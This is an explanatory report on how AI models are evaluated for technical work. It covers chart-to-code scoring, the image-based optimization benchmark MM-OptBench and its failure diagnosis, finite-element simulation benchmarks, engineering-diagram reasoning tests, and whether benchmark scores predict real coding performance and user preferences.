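Evaluators could compare the model's program with a reference program instead of judging the picture, but two correct programs may share little text, which is also a problem for BLEU scores on HumanEval. *Aligned Multi-View Scripts for Universal Chart-to-Code Generation* (2026) describes a dataset that pairs each chart with programs in Python, R and LaTeX. Reviewers checked a sample of 1,000 charts and found that the programs preserved the data in 95.2% of cases.

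Comparing the structure of the code instead of its wording doesn't fully solve the problem. *A Survey of Image-to-Code Generation for Software Engineering* (2026) lists valid but unfamiliar code as a blind spot of structural measures. ChartMimic's software has a milder form of this weakness, because it identifies the chart type from the plotting functions. In Matplotlib, `plot` and `scatter` can draw the same set of dots. A model that uses one when the reference program uses the other could lose points for chart type even if the pictures are identical.

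## How is a model tested when its answer must run in an external solver?

In solver-grounded scoring, the model writes a formal description of a problem, the evaluator runs it in a solver, and the result must match an answer verified by the benchmark's builders. In the first tests that combined this method with images, the two best models wrote programs that ran more than 90% of the time, but only about half of their programs found the right answer.

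An optimization solver is software that finds the best solution to a problem stated mathematically in terms of variables, constraints and an objective. The variables are the quantities to decide, such as how much each factory should make. The constraints are conditions the solution must meet, such as a factory's capacity. The objective is the quantity to minimize or maximize, such as total cost.

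The solver supplies the method, so the model has to state the problem correctly. It must choose the variables, constraints and objective, write them in a form the solver accepts, run the solver, and check that the result makes sense. Neither HumanEval nor ChartQA tests these steps.

### A problem with two plants

Suppose a company needs 10 tons of a product. A chart shows that a ton costs 100 at plant A and 102 at plant B, and the text says that each plant can make at most 8 tons. If a and b are the tons made at each plant, the problem is to

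minimize 100a + 102b

subject to a + b = 10, with a and b each between 0 and 8.

In Python, the solver in the SciPy library needs only a few lines:

```
from scipy.optimize import linprog

result = linprog(c=[100, 102],
                 A_eq=[[1, 1]], b_eq=[10],
                 bounds=[(0, 8), (0, 8)])
```

The solver assigns 8 tons to plant A and 2 to plant B, for a total cost of 1,004.

A program that states the problem incorrectly would still run. Without the capacity limits, the solver assigns all 10 tons to plant A and reports a cost of 1,000, but the company can't carry out that plan. Without the requirement that a + b = 10, the cheapest plan is to make nothing. SciPy's `linprog` function always minimizes, so a model has to reverse the signs of the objective's coefficients to maximize profit. Otherwise, the solver returns the least profitable plan.

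A small misreading of the chart can also change the plan. Under ChartQA's relaxed accuracy rule, any reading from 95 to 105 counts as correct when the true value is 100. The table shows what happens with three readings in that range.

| Cost read for plant A | Tons from A | Tons from B | Cost the solver reports | Actual cost of the plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 100 (correct) | 8 | 2 | 1,004 | 1,004 |
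| 101 | 8 | 2 | 1,012 | 1,004 |
| 104 | 2 | 8 | 1,024 | 1,016 |

Misreading plant A's cost per ton as 104 instead of 100 reverses the choice of the main plant, while misreading it as 101 leaves the plan unchanged and only makes the reported cost wrong. The accuracy a model needs therefore depends on how close the alternatives are in cost. If a ton from plant B cost 150, reading 104 for plant A would not change the plan.

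### How MM-OptBench builds its problems

Researchers have tested optimization modeling from text since at least 2022, when the NL4Opt competition required mathematical formulations of problems described in words. *MM-OptBench* lists eleven text-based benchmarks, including IndustryOR, ComplexOR and MIPLIB-NL. They test whether a model can choose the right variables and constraints, but the model never has to find the data in a picture.

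MM-OptBench puts much of the data into images. Its 780 problems fall into six families, which are divided into 26 types. Each type has ten easy, ten medium and ten hard problems. The text usually gives the goal and the rules, while one or more images supply the numbers and connections.

One of the easy problems is about scheduling three jobs on three machines. The image shows each job as a row of blocks labeled with a machine and a duration:

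| Job | First step | Second step | Third step |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | Machine 1, 2 units | Machine 2, 6 units | Machine 3, 7 units |
| 2 | Machine 2, 1 unit | Machine 3, 5 units | Machine 1, 6 units |
| 3 | Machine 3, 8 units | Machine 1, 5 units | Machine 2, 8 units |

According to the text, each job's steps must happen in order and without interruption, and a machine can handle only one step at a time. The goal is to finish the last job as early as possible.

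The earliest possible finishing time is 21, because job 3 alone takes 8 + 5 + 8 = 21 units and the other two jobs can fit around it if machine 3 starts with job 3. A program that always gave a free machine the next available step could choose job 3 first, since job 2 isn't ready for machine 3 until time 1. But if machine 3 waited for job 2, job 3 couldn't start until time 6 and would finish at 27 at the earliest.

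The researchers built the benchmark with software that generates problems of a chosen structure and fills in the numbers. Experts checked the structure with help from a language model, and an exact solver then found an answer and proved it was the best possible. The software produced the text, images and reference solution from the same data record, so they could not contradict one another. The researchers rejected images that were hard to read or gave away part of the solution.

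Even with automation, the team estimates that it spent 800 to 900 hours, mostly writing the generators and checking the results. Solving all 780 finished problems took only about 0.6 hours of processor time.

### How MM-OptBench scores an answer

A model must return a mathematical formulation and a Python program with a function called `solve()`. The evaluator runs the function for up to 30 minutes. For an optimization problem, the objective value it returns must match the verified optimum, normally to within one millionth. For a problem that only asks for values satisfying logical rules, the evaluator checks the values against every rule.

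Under this scoring rule, a program for the two-plant problem would fail if it returned 1,012 or 1,024 instead of 1,004. Both answers would count as correct under ChartQA's rule, which allows an error of up to 5%.

The rule allows different formulations of the same problem and different plans with the same optimal cost. It ignores the written formulation, so a model gets full credit if its program returns the right value, even if its formulation is wrong. The prompt also lets a model write its own exact algorithm instead of using a solver. A correct answer is therefore evidence that the model solved the problem, but not necessarily that it can use solver software.

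### How well did models do on MM-OptBench?

The researchers tested six general-purpose models five times each. The valid code rate and pass@1 are averages over the five runs, and pass@4 uses four of them.

| Model | Valid code rate | Pass@1 | Pass@4 |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 91.8% | 52.1% | 68.3% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 92.5% | 51.3% | 64.4% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 83.3% | 23.5% | 31.3% |
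| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 78.6% | 20.3% | 34.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 64.0% | 16.8% | 25.5% |
| GLM-4.5V | 69.0% | 15.4% | 29.1% |

GPT-5.4 and Gemini differ by about six problems at pass@1, which is too few to show that either is better. OpenAI, Google and Anthropic have all released stronger models since, so these scores are not a good guide to what the best models can do now.

The valid code rate is a poor substitute for correctness, and it is more misleading for some models than for others. GPT-5.4 and Claude Sonnet 4.6 had fairly close valid code rates, but about 57% of GPT-5.4's working programs gave the right answer, compared with 28% of Claude Sonnet 4.6's.

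GPT-5.4 and Gemini also have very different strengths, which their similar totals hide. The next table shows pass@1 for each family.

| Family | Example | GPT-5.4 | Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | Average of six models |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Networks | Sending goods through a network at the lowest cost | 39.6% | 68.5% | 28.4% |
| Location and assignment | Choosing which warehouses to open | 59.7% | 63.1% | 37.7% |
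| Scheduling | Ordering jobs on machines | 46.8% | 39.5% | 20.6% |
| Planning over time | Deciding which generators to run in each period | 43.8% | 33.7% | 23.5% |
| Routing | Planning delivery routes | 41.5% | 46.7% | 24.9% |
| Combinations and logic | Coloring a graph so that connected points differ | 82.3% | 49.2% | 42.5% |

For a company that wants help with network problems, Gemini's 29-point lead there matters far more than GPT-5.4's one-point lead overall. Much of GPT-5.4's difficulty with networks seems to come from reading the diagrams, since it did about as well as Gemini when given the data as text.

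The average pass@1 of the six models fell from 43.4% on easy problems to 30.2% on medium ones and 15.9% on hard ones. Even GPT-5.4 fell from 67.6% to 34.7%. Harder problems have more decisions that depend on one another, but their images also often contain more information, so it's unclear from the drop alone whether the models had more trouble with the mathematics or with the pictures.

Three smaller models trained for mathematical reasoning, MathCoder-VL-8B, MM-Eureka and MM-PRM, solved none of the 780 problems. Each has 7 to 8 billion parameters. Most of their failures occurred before their mathematical reasoning could affect the result. MM-PRM never returned a program in the required form, and only 6.6% of MM-Eureka's programs ran. Small models without mathematical training may have the same trouble writing solver code, so these results don't show that such training is useless for optimization.

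### Can a model repair its own answer?

A person could ask the model to check a program before using it. The researchers tried one round of revision with the three lowest-scoring general-purpose models. In one condition, the model only reviewed its earlier answer. In the other, it also received the program's output, any error messages, and a notice if the program timed out. The model did not receive the correct answer in either condition.

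| Model | Solved at first | Gain from review alone | Gain from review with program output |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 18.1% | 3.8 points | 4.8 points |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 15.6% | 2.0 points | 2.1 points |
| GLM-4.5V | 13.1% | 2.4 points | 3.7 points |

Most of the improvement came from the review itself. Seeing the program's output added only 0.1 to 1.3 points, or between one and ten problems. Error messages can help a model fix a crash, but the output of a working program may not show that the problem statement is wrong. In the two-plant example, the solver would report that it had found the optimum whether the model entered 100 or 104.

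These gains probably overstate what a user would see. The researchers asked for revisions only when the first answer was wrong, so a model had no chance to spoil a correct one. A user who doesn't know the right answer would have to ask for a revision every time. The experiment also doesn't show how much the strongest models would gain, or how much an agent would gain from several rounds of running and correcting its program.

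### Simulating physical objects

Engineers use another kind of solver to predict how an object will bend, heat up or vibrate. It uses the finite-element method, which divides the object into many small pieces, called elements, and solves the physical equations for all of them together. The engineer has to specify the object's shape and material, how it is held in place, the forces or temperatures acting on it, and how finely to divide it.

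*FEABench* (Mudur, Cui and colleagues, 2025) tests whether models can solve problems using COMSOL Multiphysics, a commercial simulation program. The main test has 15 problems described in text, most based on COMSOL's tutorials. The model writes commands that build and run the simulation, and the final value must be within 10% of the known answer.

The best system was an agent based on Gemini 1.5 Pro that could look up commands, see COMSOL's responses and revise its work. On average, 88% of its lines of code ran, but it got within 10% of the correct answer on only one problem. That match was an accident, because the agent's simulation returned COMSOL's default temperature of 20 °C, which happened to be close to the correct 18.3 °C.

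This case also shows that a percentage margin for temperature depends on the unit. The same error is 9.3% in degrees Celsius, just inside the limit, but only 0.6% in kelvins. An evaluator could avoid this problem by setting the margin as a fixed number of degrees.

COMSOL's command language caused part of the difficulty. For example, the instructions for some problems mention "Heat Transfer in Solids", and models tended to copy that name instead of using the actual command, `HeatTransfer`. When the prompt included a list of valid names, the share of physics modules in Gemini's code that existed rose from 54% to 100%. A general coding agent that wrote its own calculations in Python, without COMSOL, got within 10% on four of the 15 problems. The models in this study date from 2024, so the low scores are mainly of historical interest.

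Mohammadzadeh, Shor and colleagues (2025) designed *FEM-Bench* to test knowledge of the finite-element method separately from knowledge of a particular program. Its 33 tasks, at the level of a first graduate course, require the model to write Python functions that implement parts of the method. The evaluator compares each function's outputs with those of a reference solution. No separate simulation program runs, so the benchmark is much closer to HumanEval than to FEABench. In five attempts at each task, Gemini 3 Pro solved 30 tasks at least once and 26 every time.

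FEM-Bench also requires models to write tests for the functions. A good test must accept the correct function and reject versions with known mistakes. One faulty version swaps the beam's resistance to bending up and down with its resistance to bending sideways. A test that used a square beam would miss this mistake, because a square beam resists both equally. If the two resistances are 0.04 and 0.06, as in one of the benchmark's own tests, the swap makes the predicted bending in one direction a third too small. GPT-5 was the best at writing tests, with an average success rate of 73.8%.

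FEABench and FEM-Bench describe their problems in text, whereas *VFEAgent* (Zhang, Lao and colleagues, 2026) starts from engineering drawings with some accompanying text. The system turns each drawing into a structured list of points, connections, supports and loads. It then writes a script for Abaqus, another commercial simulation program, and revises the script if it fails. The researchers report that every simulation in a set of 15 cases ran to completion.

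But a completed simulation may describe the wrong object. When the system read the drawings, it scored only 0.60 for detecting supports and 0.65 for connections, where 1 is perfect. The scripts got full marks for supports and loads in a separate check, but a script can follow the list exactly and still repeat a mistake in it.

Such mistakes can be serious. Suppose a beam rests on a support at each end and carries a weight in the middle. If the model treats the ends as rigidly clamped, the simulation will run without error but predict only a quarter of the true deflection at the middle. Zhang, Lao and colleagues count a run as successful if the job finishes and leaves a readable results file. They don't report how the computed stresses or vibration frequencies compare with correct values, so their 100% success rate is closer to a valid code rate than to pass@1.

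| Benchmark | What the model receives | What runs | What counts as success |
|---|---|---|---|
| *MM-OptBench* | Text and images | Python, usually with an optimization solver | The result matches the verified optimum |
| FEABench (Mudur and colleagues) | Text | COMSOL Multiphysics | The result is within 10% of the known value |
| FEM-Bench (Mohammadzadeh and colleagues) | Text | Python, with no separate simulation program | The function's outputs match those of a reference solution |
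| VFEAgent's test cases (Zhang, Lao and colleagues) | A drawing and text | Abaqus | The simulation finishes and leaves a readable file |

Some engineering tasks have no single correct value to compare an answer with, because many different designs can meet the same requirements. Guo, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Toward Engineering AGI*, introduced EngDesign, which tests models on open-ended design tasks and uses simulation to validate their designs. Zhang, Lao and colleagues point out that EngDesign's structural tasks use simplified two-dimensional shapes, such as plain trusses and rectangular beams.

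Other engineering benchmarks don't run the model's answer. *EngIntervene* (Zhang, Tao and colleagues, 2026) has 3,229 questions about engineering images, including some about whether a proposed design change would work. Models choose from a list of options or write an explanation that a grader checks against set criteria. These questions can cover things that are hard to simulate, such as whether a part is easy to reach for maintenance. But a model that correctly explains why a beam needs more support may still be unable to set up the calculation of how much it needs.

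### When a wrong formulation gives the right answer

Solver-grounded scoring can give credit to a program that describes the wrong problem. In the scheduling example from MM-OptBench, suppose a model omits the rule that each machine can handle only one step at a time. Every job can then run without waiting, and the jobs take 15, 12 and 21 units. The program returns 21, which is also the correct answer, even though its schedule has machine 3 working on jobs 2 and 3 at the same time.

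The program would pass because MM-OptBench compares only the objective value for problems like this one. If the last step of job 1 took 9 units instead of 7, machine 3 would have 22 units of work and the correct answer would be 22. The faulty program would still return 21, so testing it with these durations would expose the mistake.

HumanEval runs each function on several inputs for the same reason. In MM-OptBench, the model writes the data directly into its program, so the evaluator effectively has one test per program. A model that regularly forgets the machine rule would fail many of the other scheduling problems, so passing one by chance has a limited effect on its total score. But one matching result is weaker evidence about a single program that someone intends to use. An evaluator could get more evidence by asking for a function that accepts the data as input and running it on several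 verified problems, or by checking the returned schedule against every rule.

A strict comparison can also reject a useful answer. The program that reads plant A's cost as 101 recommends the right plan but fails because its total is wrong. A plan that costs 0.1% more than the best one also fails, although a company might be happy to use it. Reporting whether a plan meets all the constraints and how much worse it is than the optimum would give a user more information than pass or fail.

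MM-OptBench is also limited because its images are cleaner than most working documents. Software drew them from complete and consistent data, and the team checked that they were readable. In a company, the model might have to combine a scanned table, an outdated map and a handwritten correction, and these might disagree or leave out a number. The right response may then be to ask a question, which MM-OptBench doesn't test.

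The researchers did test one kind of poorer image by shrinking the pictures for the same three models from the revision experiment. Average accuracy was 16.1% at full size and 15.6% when the width and height were 60% of the original. It fell to 11.0% at 40% and 2.4% at 20%. The models could therefore tolerate some loss of detail, but the test did not cover stains, crossings-out or contradictions, because the smaller images were still clean diagrams.

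## When a model fails a combined task, did it misread the image or go wrong afterwards?

Both kinds of error are common. In an analysis of 3,302 failures on MM-OptBench, the models misread the data in about 62% of cases, and read it correctly but went wrong afterwards in about 33%. When the researchers supplied the correct data as text, the models solved many more problems but still failed nearly half. Separate chart-reading and coding scores would not have predicted this, because neither is measured on the combined task's problems.

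### Can two separate scores predict a combined one?

Suppose a program needs 20 values from a chart, and a model reads each value correctly 95% of the time. If the errors are independent, the chance of reading all 20 correctly is 0.95²⁰, or 36%. To get all 20 right on nine charts out of ten, the model would need an accuracy of 99.5% per value.

| Accuracy per value | All 5 values right | All 20 values right | All 100 values right |
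|---|---|---|---|
| 95% | 77% | 36% | 0.6% |
| 99% | 95% | 82% | 37% |
| 99.9% | 99.5% | 98% | 90% |

Real reading errors are probably not independent. A model that misjudges the scale of an axis may get every value on that chart wrong and then read the next chart perfectly. At one extreme, a model with 95% accuracy per value would read 95% of charts perfectly and get every value wrong on the rest. At the other, it would make exactly one error on every chart and never read all 20 values correctly. A model with 95% accuracy per value could therefore read anywhere from 0% to 95% of charts without error.

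The model also has to write the program, so

chance of success = chance of reading the data correctly × chance of writing a correct program from correct data

Claude 3.5 Sonnet scored about 90.5% on ChartQA and 92% on HumanEval. If both scores held on a task that needed both skills, the model would succeed between 82.5% and 90.5% of the time. The lower figure assumes the two kinds of failure never occur on the same problem, and the higher one assumes they overlap as much as possible. On HumanEval-V, where the model must write a short function from a diagram, a later release of Claude 3.5 Sonnet solved 36.8% of the problems.

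No assumption about overlap can explain a gap of more than 45 points. The scores don't carry over, because a ChartQA question may depend on only one or two values and allow a 5% margin of error, whereas a HumanEval-V diagram has to convey a whole rule. The formula only works if both probabilities are measured on the same problems as the combined task.

### How MM-OptBench diagnoses a failure

*MM-OptBench* measures both steps on the same problems. Whenever a model failed, the researchers sent it the same text and images in a new request and asked it only to list the data, such as costs, capacities or processing times. Software then compared the list with the record used to generate the problem.

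Six models each attempted 780 problems, and 3,302 of their 4,680 answers were wrong. The lists contained wrong data for 2,049 of the failures (62.1%) and matched the record for 1,079 (32.7%). The other 174 (5.2%) were unresolved because the software couldn't parse the list or the follow-up request didn't finish.

An answer that misreads the image may also contain other errors. To test the models without requiring them to read the images, the researchers gave them the correct data as text, a method called oracle reading. The models then solved 51.7% of the problems, up from 29.4%, and had 1,043 fewer failures. That is only about half of the 2,049 failures with misread data, so many of those answers would probably have failed even with the correct data.

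Of the remaining failures, 59.1% came from wrong formulations or solution methods, such as a missing constraint. Another 30.3% came from programs that crashed or ran out of time, and 10.6% came from answers the evaluator couldn't use.

| Model | Solved from text and images | Solved with correct data supplied | Share of failures with misread data |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 53.1% | 74.2% | 82.0% |
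| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 51.5% | 69.1% | 64.8% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 23.8% | 67.7% | 75.8% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 18.1% | 42.8% | 53.7% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 16.5% | 31.3% | 51.9% |
| GLM-4.5V | 13.6% | 25.3% | 55.3% |

(These scores come from a single run, so they differ slightly from the five-run averages in the previous section.)

Claude Sonnet 4.6 gained the most from being given the correct data as text. It was 29 points behind GPT-5.4 when both models worked from the images, but only 6.5 points behind when both had the text. A company that keeps its data in spreadsheets might find the two models similarly useful, while one that works from diagrams would see a large difference.

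GPT-5.4's share in the last column, 82.0%, is higher than Qwen-VL-Max's because GPT-5.4 had only 58 failures with correctly read data, compared with 288 for Qwen-VL-Max. The higher share doesn't mean that GPT-5.4 read worse, since the two models had similar numbers of failures with misread data, 300 for GPT-5.4 and 338 for Qwen-VL-Max.

Supplying the correct data barely helped the three small models trained for mathematical reasoning. MM-Eureka solved one of 780 problems, and the other two solved none. The general model that MM-Eureka is based on solved none of the 260 easy problems even with the data supplied, so the difficulty existed before the mathematical training.

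### How many problems did the models read correctly?

The results allow two rough estimates of the share of problems that the models read correctly. One uses oracle reading, in which someone supplies the data. It assumes that a model can solve a problem only if it reads the data correctly, and that it then succeeds as often as it does with oracle reading. Under these assumptions, the share is 29.4/51.7, or about 57%.

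The failure counts give another estimate of how often the models read the data correctly, assuming that they did so for every problem they solved and that the follow-up request shows how they read the rest. The 1,378 solved problems and 1,079 failures with matching data make up 2,457 of the 4,680 answers, or 52.5%. If the models also read the data correctly in all the unresolved cases, the share is 56.2%.

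The overall estimates are close, but they disagree for some of the models.

| Model | Read correctly, from oracle reading | Read correctly, from failure counts |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5.4 | 72% | 61–62% |
| Gemini 3.1 Pro Preview | 75% | 64–69% |
| Claude Sonnet 4.6 | 35% | 36–42% |
| Qwen3-VL-Plus | 42% | 53–56% |
| Qwen-VL-Max | 53% | 53–57% |
| GLM-4.5V | 54% | 47–52% |
| All six | 57% | 53–56% |

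GPT-5.4 solved 88% of the problems it apparently read correctly, but only 74% of all problems when it had the correct data. The easiest problems may have the most readable images, in which case the estimate from oracle reading is too high.

Qwen3-VL-Plus shows the opposite pattern, solving 34% of the problems it apparently read correctly and 43% of all problems when given the data. It may have misread some problems the first time and read them correctly in the follow-up. The supplied data were also neatly organized, which may have helped it set up the problems. The overall figure of a little over half is plausible, but the figures for single models could easily be off by ten points.

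The main weakness of the diagnosis is that the follow-up is a separate request, so, as the researchers point out, it doesn't show which data the model used in its original answer. If every failure came from misreading, and each new reading were a fresh attempt with the 36% chance of success from the 20-value example, the follow-up would find correctly read data in about 36% of the failures, close to the 32.7% it actually found. Oracle reading rules out this extreme case, because the models failed 48% of the problems even with the correct data.

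An evaluator could tell which error occurred by having the model first list the data it reads from the image, then write its program from that list. The researchers instead asked for the list and the program separately, so that a formatting mistake in the list couldn't spoil a correct program.

Strict comparisons can also make a correct reading look wrong. In *Enginuity*, Kumar, Motiyani and colleagues (2026) asked four models to list the numbered parts in diagrams from military repair manuals. The models found 61% to 87% of the parts, but their descriptions shared few words with the official ones. For example, "self-locking nut" lost points because the manual has "NUT, SELF-LOCKING, HE". Wording matters less in MM-OptBench, where much of the data is numbers and connections.

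### Do models that understand a diagram also reason well with it?

Engineering benchmarks that score these abilities separately suggest that they often don't. *Do VLMs Reason Like Engineers?* (Wasiq, Tawseeq and colleagues, 2026) introduced EngVQA, a set of 696 problems with diagrams from five subjects, including thermodynamics and fluid mechanics. The model writes its solution in eight stages. A judge model starts each stage at 10 points and deducts between 2 and 10 for each error. The table shows four of the stages.

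| Stage | Gemini 2.5 Flash | Qwen3-VL-8B |
|---|---|---|
| Reading the diagram | 8.72 | 7.49 |
| Choosing equations | 8.14 | 4.40 |
| Algebra and arithmetic | 4.34 | 2.30 |
| Final answer | 5.74 | 3.41 |

Both models did much better at reading the diagram than at the calculation. Qwen3-VL-8B also had trouble choosing the right equations, which Gemini 2.5 Flash usually managed.

A single misreading can still ruin a solution. In one thermodynamics problem, the model overlooked the stops drawn inside a cylinder and assumed the piston could keep moving at constant pressure. The volume stays constant once the piston reaches the stops, so the later calculations were wrong. In a fluid mechanics problem, the model got the physics wrong. It calculated that a jet leaving a nozzle into the open air had a pressure about 364 kilopascals above its surroundings, when the correct difference is zero.

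The share of errors due to misreading also depends on the topic. In a pilot study with an older Gemini model, misread diagrams accounted for more than half of the errors in some topics, such as the twisting of shafts.

The exact EngVQA scores deserve little weight. Wasiq and colleagues report a correlation of 0.975 between the judge's scores and human ratings, but the nine human raters saw the judge's score and could move it by at most two points, so a high correlation was almost guaranteed. The scores also depend heavily on which judge is used. One judge gave Gemini 2.5 Flash an overall score of 2.9 out of 10, and another gave it 0.9.

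EngIntervene, the benchmark of engineering images by Zhang and colleagues, has four levels: identifying parts and their functions, explaining how the parts interact, diagnosing faults, and judging design changes. Of two versions of Qwen3-VL with 8 billion parameters, one reasons at length before it answers. That version scored almost the same as the other on identification (49.2% against 49.7%) but higher on design changes (42.7% against 27.5%).

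Better identification doesn't always lead to better reasoning either. When the researchers trained three small models further on engineering questions and answers, all three improved at identification but got worse at the other levels. Qwen3.5-4B, for example, rose from 44.9% to 49.8% on identification but fell from 29.2% to 14.2% on explaining how parts interact. The declines may be a side effect of the training method, which taught the models to imitate reference answers.

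Zhang and colleagues conclude that recognizing objects and their functions is "necessary but not sufficient" for engineering reasoning. The results support "not sufficient" well, but the evidence for "necessary" is weaker. Gemma 4 31B scored 51.3% on design changes with or without the images, because the text often contains enough information for partial credit. Identification scores fell by 15 to 24 points without the images.

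The levels also use different questions, and only identification is multiple choice. A low diagnosis score therefore can't show whether the model misread those diagrams.

The design-change questions show how often an answer can be partly right and still fail. Claude Opus 4.7 earned 67.8% of the available credit, but only 30.8% of its answers met every requirement. A good design change has to solve the problem without breaking anything else. Of 71 Claude answers that achieved the goal and had separate scores for the other constraints, 25 failed at least one of those constraints. The arithmetic is similar to that of the 20 chart values. An answer with a 67.8% chance of meeting each of three independent requirements would meet all three only 31% of the time.

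### The case for testing one skill at a time

Zhou, Wang and colleagues (2025) left images out of the engineering problems in *EngiBench*, though they acknowledge that real engineering problems often include diagrams. They argue that differences in how well models process images would make it harder to compare the models' engineering reasoning. Many models at the time also lacked reliable image input.

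The cause of a failure is easier to identify when a problem has no images, because the model can't have misread one. Zhou and colleagues rewrote text-only problems with the necessary formulas and definitions included, and again as pure mathematics without the engineering context. On problems of medium difficulty, Qwen2.5-7B gained 16.6% from the added knowledge and another 15.5% from the mathematical version. It apparently lacked some of the knowledge and also struggled to turn a description into mathematics. Gemini 2.5 Flash gained only 2.4% and 2.5% from the same changes.

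A text-only test can also check each step of a calculation. *EngTrace* (Gull, Safder and colleagues, 2025) used code to generate engineering problems with every intermediate value known. The best five of the eleven models got 97% to 99% of the final answers right. Experts who read 137 wrong answers from four models attributed most of them to calculation slips rather than misunderstood concepts.

Errors still accumulated without images. Gull and colleagues found that each additional intermediate value raised the odds of a wrong answer by about 21%. At that rate, ten more values would raise an error rate of 2% to about 12%.

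Text-only tests are therefore good for finding weaknesses in knowledge, reasoning and calculation. A model that fails an engineering problem with all the facts written out is unlikely to succeed when it also has to find them in a diagram. But a high text-only score is a poor predictor of how well the model will do with the diagram. Claude Sonnet 4.6 solved 67.7% of MM-OptBench's problems when the data was given as text, but only 23.8% with the original images.

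Oracle reading keeps most of the advantages of a single-skill test because it uses the same problems with and without the reading step. HumanEval and ChartQA share no problems, so comparing a model's scores on them can't show which step caused a failure on a task that needs both skills.

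## What can benchmark scores tell someone deciding whether to use a model for technical work?

Benchmark scores can help a buyer choose which models to try, but they are weak evidence that a model will do a particular job well. In a comparison of ten models, HumanEval scores did not usefully predict which would be best at fixing real software. Tests that more closely resemble the job tend to predict performance better, although two prominent tests built from real software projects had serious faults.

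### Does HumanEval predict how well a model fixes real software?

Developers usually build a language model in two stages. They first train a base model on a huge collection of text and code, then train it further to follow instructions and use tools. The second stage is expensive, so they want to know in advance which base models are worth training further.

In *Before They Can Solve*, Yu, Bukharin and colleagues (2026) tested whether ordinary coding benchmarks can help with this decision. They compared ten base models' scores on six benchmarks with the finished models' scores on SWE-bench Verified, a set of 500 Python repair tasks.

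They used Spearman's rank correlation, which compares the order of the models rather than their exact scores. If d is the difference between a model's two ranks, n is the number of models and there are no ties, then

rank correlation = 1 − 6Σd² / (n(n² − 1))

The correlation is 1 if the two orders match, −1 if one is the reverse of the other, and close to 0 if they are unrelated. With ten models, swapping two adjacent models lowers it from 1 to 1 − 12/990, or 0.988. The table also gives the correlations with Terminal-Bench 2.1, a set of tasks that an agent carries out by typing commands.

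| Benchmark for the base model | What the model does | Correlation with SWE-bench Verified | Correlation with Terminal-Bench 2.1 |
|---|---|---|---|
| RepoBench | Completes code using other files in the project | 0.830 | 0.505 |
| CRUXEval-O | Predicts a program's output | 0.758 | 0.523 |
| LiveCodeBench | Solves programming contest problems | 0.455 | 0.383 |
| CRUXEval-I | Finds an input that gives a stated output | 0.394 | 0.201 |
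| MBPP | Writes short functions | 0.091 | 0.036 |
| HumanEval | Writes short functions | −0.394 | −0.571 |

RepoBench and CRUXEval-O scores appear to have helped somewhat in ordering these models, while HumanEval scores appear not to have helped. The negative figures for HumanEval are not a reason for a buyer to prefer models with low scores. With ten models, two unrelated rankings would have a correlation above 0.65 or below -0.65 about one time in twenty, and neither HumanEval figure is that far from zero.

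Yu and colleagues think the main reason is that scores on the easier tests are close together. The base models all scored between 67.2% and 86.0% on MBPP, while the finished models scored between 38.8% and 80.6% on SWE-bench Verified. When scores are close, their order can be due to chance, especially on a test as small as HumanEval.

Cognition's *Introducing SWE-2* (2026) has a clear example of bunching. Cognition, which sells the coding agent Devin, tested its new model, SWE-2, and six others on two versions of Terminal-Bench. Six of the seven models scored between 88.3% and 92.8% on version 2.1, but between 20.3% and 57.9% on the harder version 4. SWE-2 came first on version 2.1 and fourth on version 4.

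But bunched scores can't fully explain why HumanEval was a poor predictor. RepoBench scores covered an even narrower range than MBPP scores, from 73.2% to 82.8%, yet RepoBench was the best predictor of the six. In Cognition's table, the rankings on the two versions of Terminal-Bench still have a rank correlation of 0.71, so bunching can hide the size of the gaps while mostly preserving the order.

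The skills each benchmark tests probably matter too. An agent that repairs a project has to use code from other files and work out what existing code does. RepoBench tests the first skill and CRUXEval-O tests the second, but HumanEval tests neither. Some developers may also have trained their base models on exercises similar to HumanEval's. In the experiment by Matton and colleagues, such training raised a model's HumanEval score but not its score on new problems.

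Yu and colleagues draw cautious conclusions. Their study covers only ten models and gives no confidence intervals, and the finished models came from laboratories that used different training methods and testing software. As a partial check, they trained three of the base models in the same way, and their order did not change. The study also concerns base models, while most buyers look up scores for finished ones.

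### Tests built from real work

To predict better, Yu and colleagues made new tests from the records of agents that had successfully repaired a project. They replayed each record and ran the project's own tests after every code change to find the step that finally fixed the problem. They then gave a base model everything before that step. The first test measured the probability the model assigned to the recorded fix. In the second, the model picked the fix from four options, and in the third, it had 32 attempts to finish the repair itself.

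These tests had rank correlations of 0.964, 0.867 and 0.951 with SWE-bench Verified. The comparison with the older benchmarks is not controlled, because Yu and colleagues chose the records themselves. Still, all three tests, with correlations of 0.796 to 0.930, also predicted Terminal-Bench scores better than any of the six older benchmarks did.

The simpler approach of giving base models the complete repair tasks didn't work, because a test that is far too hard separates models no better than one that is far too easy. Five of the six base models solved none of the tasks. The other, from Qwen, solved 20.2%, but its finished version ranked only fourth among the six finished models.

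### Do users prefer the model with the higher scores?

*How can we assess human-agent interactions?* (Chen, Malhotra and colleagues, 2026) compared benchmark results with the opinions of people using the coding agent OpenHands for their own work. OpenHands can run on different models. The study covered more than 36,000 sessions by about 15,000 users, who could rate the agent from one to five stars each time it finished a piece of work. About 5% of the sessions received a rating.

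The researchers assigned each new conversation to a model at random. In one trial, users rated Claude Sonnet 4 about 6% higher than Claude 3.7 Sonnet, and in another they rated GPT-5 about 8% lower than Claude Sonnet 4. All three models date from 2025, but the differences between their user ratings and benchmark scores are still informative.

The researchers sorted the rated sessions into seven types of task and matched each type with a benchmark. The table shows GPT-5's lead over Claude Sonnet 4 on each measure. A negative number means Claude was ahead.

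| Type of task | GPT-5's lead on the benchmark | GPT-5's lead in user ratings |
|---|---|---|
| Fixing automated build and test runs | 28.9% | 24.1% |
| Testing code | 21.8% | 4.0% |
| Writing a program from scratch | 19.0% | −17.9% |
| Fixing problems with incomplete descriptions | 15.8% | −6.1% |
| Research | 14.6% | −7.8% |
| Fixing problems in existing code | 1.8% | 7.5% |
| Administrative tasks | −0.8% | −4.6% |

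GPT-5 scored higher on six of the seven benchmarks, but users preferred Claude Sonnet 4 for four of the seven types of task.

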